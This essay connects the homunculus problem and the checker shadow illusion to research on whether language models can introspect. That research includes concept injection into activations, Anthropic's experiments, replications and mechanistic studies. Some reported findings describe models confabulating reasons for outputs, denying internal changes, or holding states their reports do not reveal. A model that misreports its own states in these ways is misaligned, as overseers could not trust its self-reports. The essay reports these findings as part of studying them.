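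A simple Bayesian model of the brain avoids the picture but doesn't represent how an illusion persists after someone knows the truth. It contains propositions, each with a probability that changes with evidence. Suppose the probability that the two patches match starts at 0.05, which is odds of 1 to 19. The photo editor then gives a result that is 1,900 times as likely if they match as if they don't. The odds become 100 to 1, and the probability rises to about 0.99, but nothing in the model corresponds to A still looking darker. An intermediate probability wouldn't help, because it would represent doubt, and someone who has checked the patches isn't in doubt.

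The fault is easy to repair in a robot. Suppose it stores an estimate of each square's surface, computed from the camera image, and a record of what the photo editor showed. It uses the estimates to answer which square looks darker and the record to answer whether the patches match. The record doesn't change the estimates, because the program that computes them never uses it. The robot therefore gives the same two answers as a person, and no part of it watches a picture. This explains the reports but doesn't settle whether anything looks any way to the robot. Demski would also want more than a mechanism for a single illusion.

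### Observing the glass

People who know some science often say that we never observe objects directly, only raw sensory data. On this view, when a glass falls off a counter, we observe the light and infer the glass.

Demski asks where this observing is supposed to happen. Two candidates are the retina and the first area of the visual cortex, and both pass on their signals imperfectly. The optic nerve carries only a compressed version of what light does at the retina, and the brain has already processed the signals by the time they reach the visual cortex. Every stage loses some information and does some interpreting, so picking one as the place where observation happens puts a homunculus just behind it.

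He concludes that there really is a glass and that we observe it. Ryle thought much the same about robins and football matches. The argument about stages doesn't prove this by itself, since someone could conclude that nobody observes anything. But then we would need a new word for the difference between the person who watched the glass fall and the person who heard about it afterwards. It seems better to say that the person observes the glass, and that the retina, nerve and cortex are how she does it.

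This view has a price, which Demski accepts. Observing a glass doesn't reveal every scratch on it, and even a direct observation can be wrong, because the falling glass might be a film. Standard Bayesian updating doesn't allow for this. When an agent observes E, its new probability for any hypothesis H is

P_new(H) = P(H | E)

If H is E itself, its probability after the update is 1, and no later update of this kind can lower it. So an agent that had observed "a glass fell" could never find out about the projector.

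One way round this is to choose a safer E, such as "my camera produced these numbers". But this makes raw data the thing observed again, and a memory fault can corrupt numbers as well. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule for uncertain observations:

P_new(H) = q P(H | E) + (1 − q) P(H | not E)

Here q is the agent's new probability for E. It can be 0.95 instead of 1, which lets the agent later change its mind about the glass. But Jeffrey's rule takes q as given, so something else has to explain why a look at the glass produces 0.95 and not 0.6. In a robot, that explanation would lie in the image-processing program.

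### Why people report an observer

Dennett's *Consciousness Explained* recommends a method called heterophenomenology, which treats what people say about their experience as data. An anthropologist can record a people's beliefs about a forest god without sharing those beliefs, then ask why the people hold them. Similarly, a psychologist can record "A looks darker" and "I know they match", then look for brain processes that would lead someone to say both. The explanation needn't include an inner screen on which A is darker.

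Dennett's method doesn't assume a viewer, but it doesn't supply an explanation, so a careless psychologist could follow it and still propose a little man. The account of the robot with separate estimates and records is the sort of theory the method requires. A critic can also object that explaining what people say about an experience doesn't explain the experience itself, which is why the method gives Demski only part of what he wants.

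Another reply to Demski uses global workspace theory, which holds that a shared system in the brain makes selected information available to many other systems. On this proposal, "I" mostly refers to the workspace, which has learned to query the visual system. For example, if someone asks whether the nail you are hammering into a wall is horizontal or vertical, you picture the scene to find out. The workspace has also learned a query for which of two things is darker, which normally works well but gives the wrong answer for this image. The workspace can get the right answer in another way, such as by using the photo editor, but it can't rewire an adult visual system.

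This account adds some anatomical detail to the robot's two stores and explains why the illusion persists. It avoids a viewer only if someone can say what a query is. If the workspace inspects the visual system's answer as a person would, the account still relies on a Cartesian theater. The proposal is that the workspace fixes some of the visual system's variables and lets the others settle, and what it does next depends on one of the resulting values, which requires no viewer. Demski asked how a high-level system could query something like a line, since the higher levels leave out such details. The answer was that many connections in the brain skip levels, which makes the proposal possible but doesn't show how it works.

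Steven Byrnes, who works on brain-like AI, explains the "me" in "my brain shows me". In his account, the brain constantly builds models to predict what will happen next. A rock in the hand soon stops being surprising. Television static is unpredictable, but we stop paying attention to the specks. A live mouse keeps doing things that are both surprising and hard to ignore, so the brain models it as having a source of surprise inside it. Sometimes the surprising movements tend to lead to the same result, as when someone's hand wanders about and ends up bringing a coffee cup to their lips. The brain then models the person as wanting that result.

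The brain then applies this kind of model to itself. An appealing idea comes up, planning follows in ways nobody could have predicted in detail, and the idea often comes true. The brain models this pattern as something inside that wants things and makes decisions. Byrnes, following Dennett, calls this the homunculus. It is part of a learned model, and Byrnes thinks nothing in the brain corresponds to it. People can therefore sincerely report an inner decider without having one.

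If the homunculus is something people learn, it should vary between them. Byrnes points out that the Roman poet Lucretius placed the mind in the chest, and that some people say their sense of an inner self has disappeared. He also cites a list of where different cultures locate the self, but this evidence is weaker because the list comes from a 1979 book about improvised theatre, and he couldn't trace one of the peoples it names. The account also explains less about the checker shadow than about decisions. It may explain why people say the brain shows *them* something, but we still need the visual calculation to explain why A looks darker.

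*Homunculus* suggests more generally that the experiencer appears when a system takes its own cognition as an object. The system could then take that act as an object too, and so on, but a finite brain has to stop somewhere. The suggestion isn't circular, because the last level is supposed not to be an observer. I think the paper goes too far when it adds that cognition may have no distinct contents without introspection. The doorway-finding robot responds differently to doorways and blank walls without ever examining itself.

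### What an honest report would be

Demski came to this problem by wondering what it would mean for GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, to be honest. An honest person tells us how things seem to them. Suppose a model that can process images is given the checkerboard and writes, "A looks darker to me." It might write this because it computed a darker surface for A, or because it was trained on many descriptions of the illusion and is producing what people usually write.

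Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, proposes four conditions for a report that shows awareness of an internal state:

1. The report is accurate.
2. It depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different report.
3. This dependence is internal, and doesn't go through text the model has already written.
4. The model represents the fact that it is in the state before reporting it, and doesn't just turn the state into words.

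If a model says it is a language model because it was trained to say so, its report is accurate but fails the second condition. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a failure of the third condition found by Song and colleagues, who asked models to report their temperature, the setting that controls how randomly they choose words. Models that had just written a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting was, and another model could guess the temperature equally well from the same text. The fourth condition is the hardest to check. If researchers push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may say "love" only because that word has become likely.

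We could apply the second condition to the checkerboard by changing the model's internal estimate of A's surface. If the model still wrote that A looked darker, its report wouldn't have been about that estimate.

### Injecting a thought

Lindsey's experiments, which Anthropic published in 2025, work in much this way. To find a pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations as it was about to answer "Tell me about bread", and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it and asked whether it detected one. On some trials, Lindsey added the bread pattern to the activations at one layer while the model processed the question and answered. The prompt was the same with or without the injection, so the model couldn't tell from the prompt whether a pattern had been added.

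A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, named the concept correctly and answered coherently. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded about 20 percent of the time at the best injection layer and strength. None of Anthropic's publicly released models reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. Injections didn't make the models answer yes more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain the result.

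In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm, so the injected pattern had affected its words without producing a correct report. The successful answers also contain claims that nobody can check, such as that a thought felt intrusive. Lindsey counts only the detection and naming of the concept as verified, and says that the evidence for the fourth condition is indirect.

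In another experiment, Lindsey made the model appear to have answered "bread" when the word was out of place, then asked whether it had meant to say that. It usually said it was an accident. When Lindsey injected the bread pattern before the word, the model more often said it had meant it, and sometimes made up a reason. Injecting the pattern after the word didn't have this effect. The model's answer about intention therefore depended on a trace of its earlier state, even when it invented the reason.

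### Detecting that something is wrong

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither gave a false positive, in 30 and 50 trials respectively. Qwen detected 54 percent of injections at its best layer, counting only coherent answers, but it never named more than 14 percent correctly at any layer. Three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". If the models had some access to the content, we would expect wrong guesses to resemble the injected concept, but they didn't. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without being able to identify it.

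They also found more bias than Lindsey did. At one setting, in 29 percent of trials Qwen said that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16 percent it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims at that setting, so bias does not explain the whole effect.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether models can tell an injection from an odd prompt. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had passed the original test, but they often described these trials as injections. Even when given a separate option for a manipulated prompt, they couldn't tell the two apart. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be responding to anything irregular. They add that a simple rule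 that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations got too large could pass the original test.

The robot uses a rule like that when it slows down because its estimate of the ball's position is jumping around. Whether to call this introspection depends on what we want to use the word for. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) count the detection of an internal change as introspective if it also meets Lindsey's conditions, while Singh and colleagues require the system to represent its own states as such.

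Researchers have started to find the parts that produce these reports. Zou and colleagues injected a pattern at one of ten positions in a text and asked the model to name the position or say there had been no injection. Three models named the right position 44 to 66 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing among the ten. One small group of components, the gate heads, affected whether the model reported a position at all. One or two others, the router heads, affected which position it named. When the researchers combined gate outputs from an injection at one position with router outputs from an injection at another, the answer usually matched the router outputs. Neither group could do the whole job, so this is the kind of breakdown Dennett sought with his flow charts.

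Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that the model Gemma 3 27B has features that make it answer "no" by default, and that an injection activates other features that suppress them. When they removed one direction from the model's activations to make it refuse fewer requests, its detection of injections rose from 11 to 64 percent, while false positives rose from 0 to 7 percent. A model may therefore deny an internal change because it was trained to deny having thoughts, rather than because the change left no usable trace.

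A model's ability to report one internal change doesn't show that it could report others. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered a model's processing of one sentence out of nine and asked which it was. Early in training, a linear probe could find the sentence 98 percent of the time, while the model answered at chance. By the end, the model was right 90 percent of the time. Even before training, when the network's weights were random, the probe was right 37 percent of the time. The altered sentence leaves such an obvious trace that finding it is weak evidence that the model could explain its reasoning.

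*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a state that researchers could decode at the point where a model formed its answer, although the model's reports gave almost no sign of it. The researchers injected what they call a pain state, which changed the model's behaviour, and they could train the model to name it without error. Without that training, none of the ways they asked about it produced more reports than the controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. So a model may have a state that its reports don't reveal, but this experiment doesn't show that the state hurts.

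### Seen or thought

People looking at the checker shadow can keep how A looks separate from what they know about it. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that process images can do something similar. They showed a model a picture, injected a concept, and asked what it saw, whether there was an injected thought and, if so, what it was. Only one of six models, Gemma 3 27B, clearly did better than it would have if the injection had just made the concept's word more likely. With a blank grey image, it named the concept as a thought, and not as something it saw, in 35 percent of trials. It gave 3 false alarms in 972 trials.

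The separation broke down easily. When the image showed some other object, the success rate fell to 3 percent. With a blank image and a stronger injection, the model said it saw the concept in about half of trials. When the researchers injected the concept into the part of the network's activity that carries the image, the model also reported seeing it about half the time and almost never reported a thought. If the prompt asked about injected thoughts before asking what was in the image, the model reported no injected thoughts. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues could restore the correct reports by changing the activations at a later layer, so the information was still there.

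The researchers then gave the model ordinary photographs without mentioning thoughts. After an injection into the image activity, 87 percent of its captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the photograph. But when they asked directly whether the object was there, the model answered yes less than 20 percent of the time. Asking which answer reveals what the model really saw assumes that it had settled on one view of the photograph before anyone asked. The experiment gives no reason to think so, since the caption and the yes-or-no answer can draw on the same activations in different ways.
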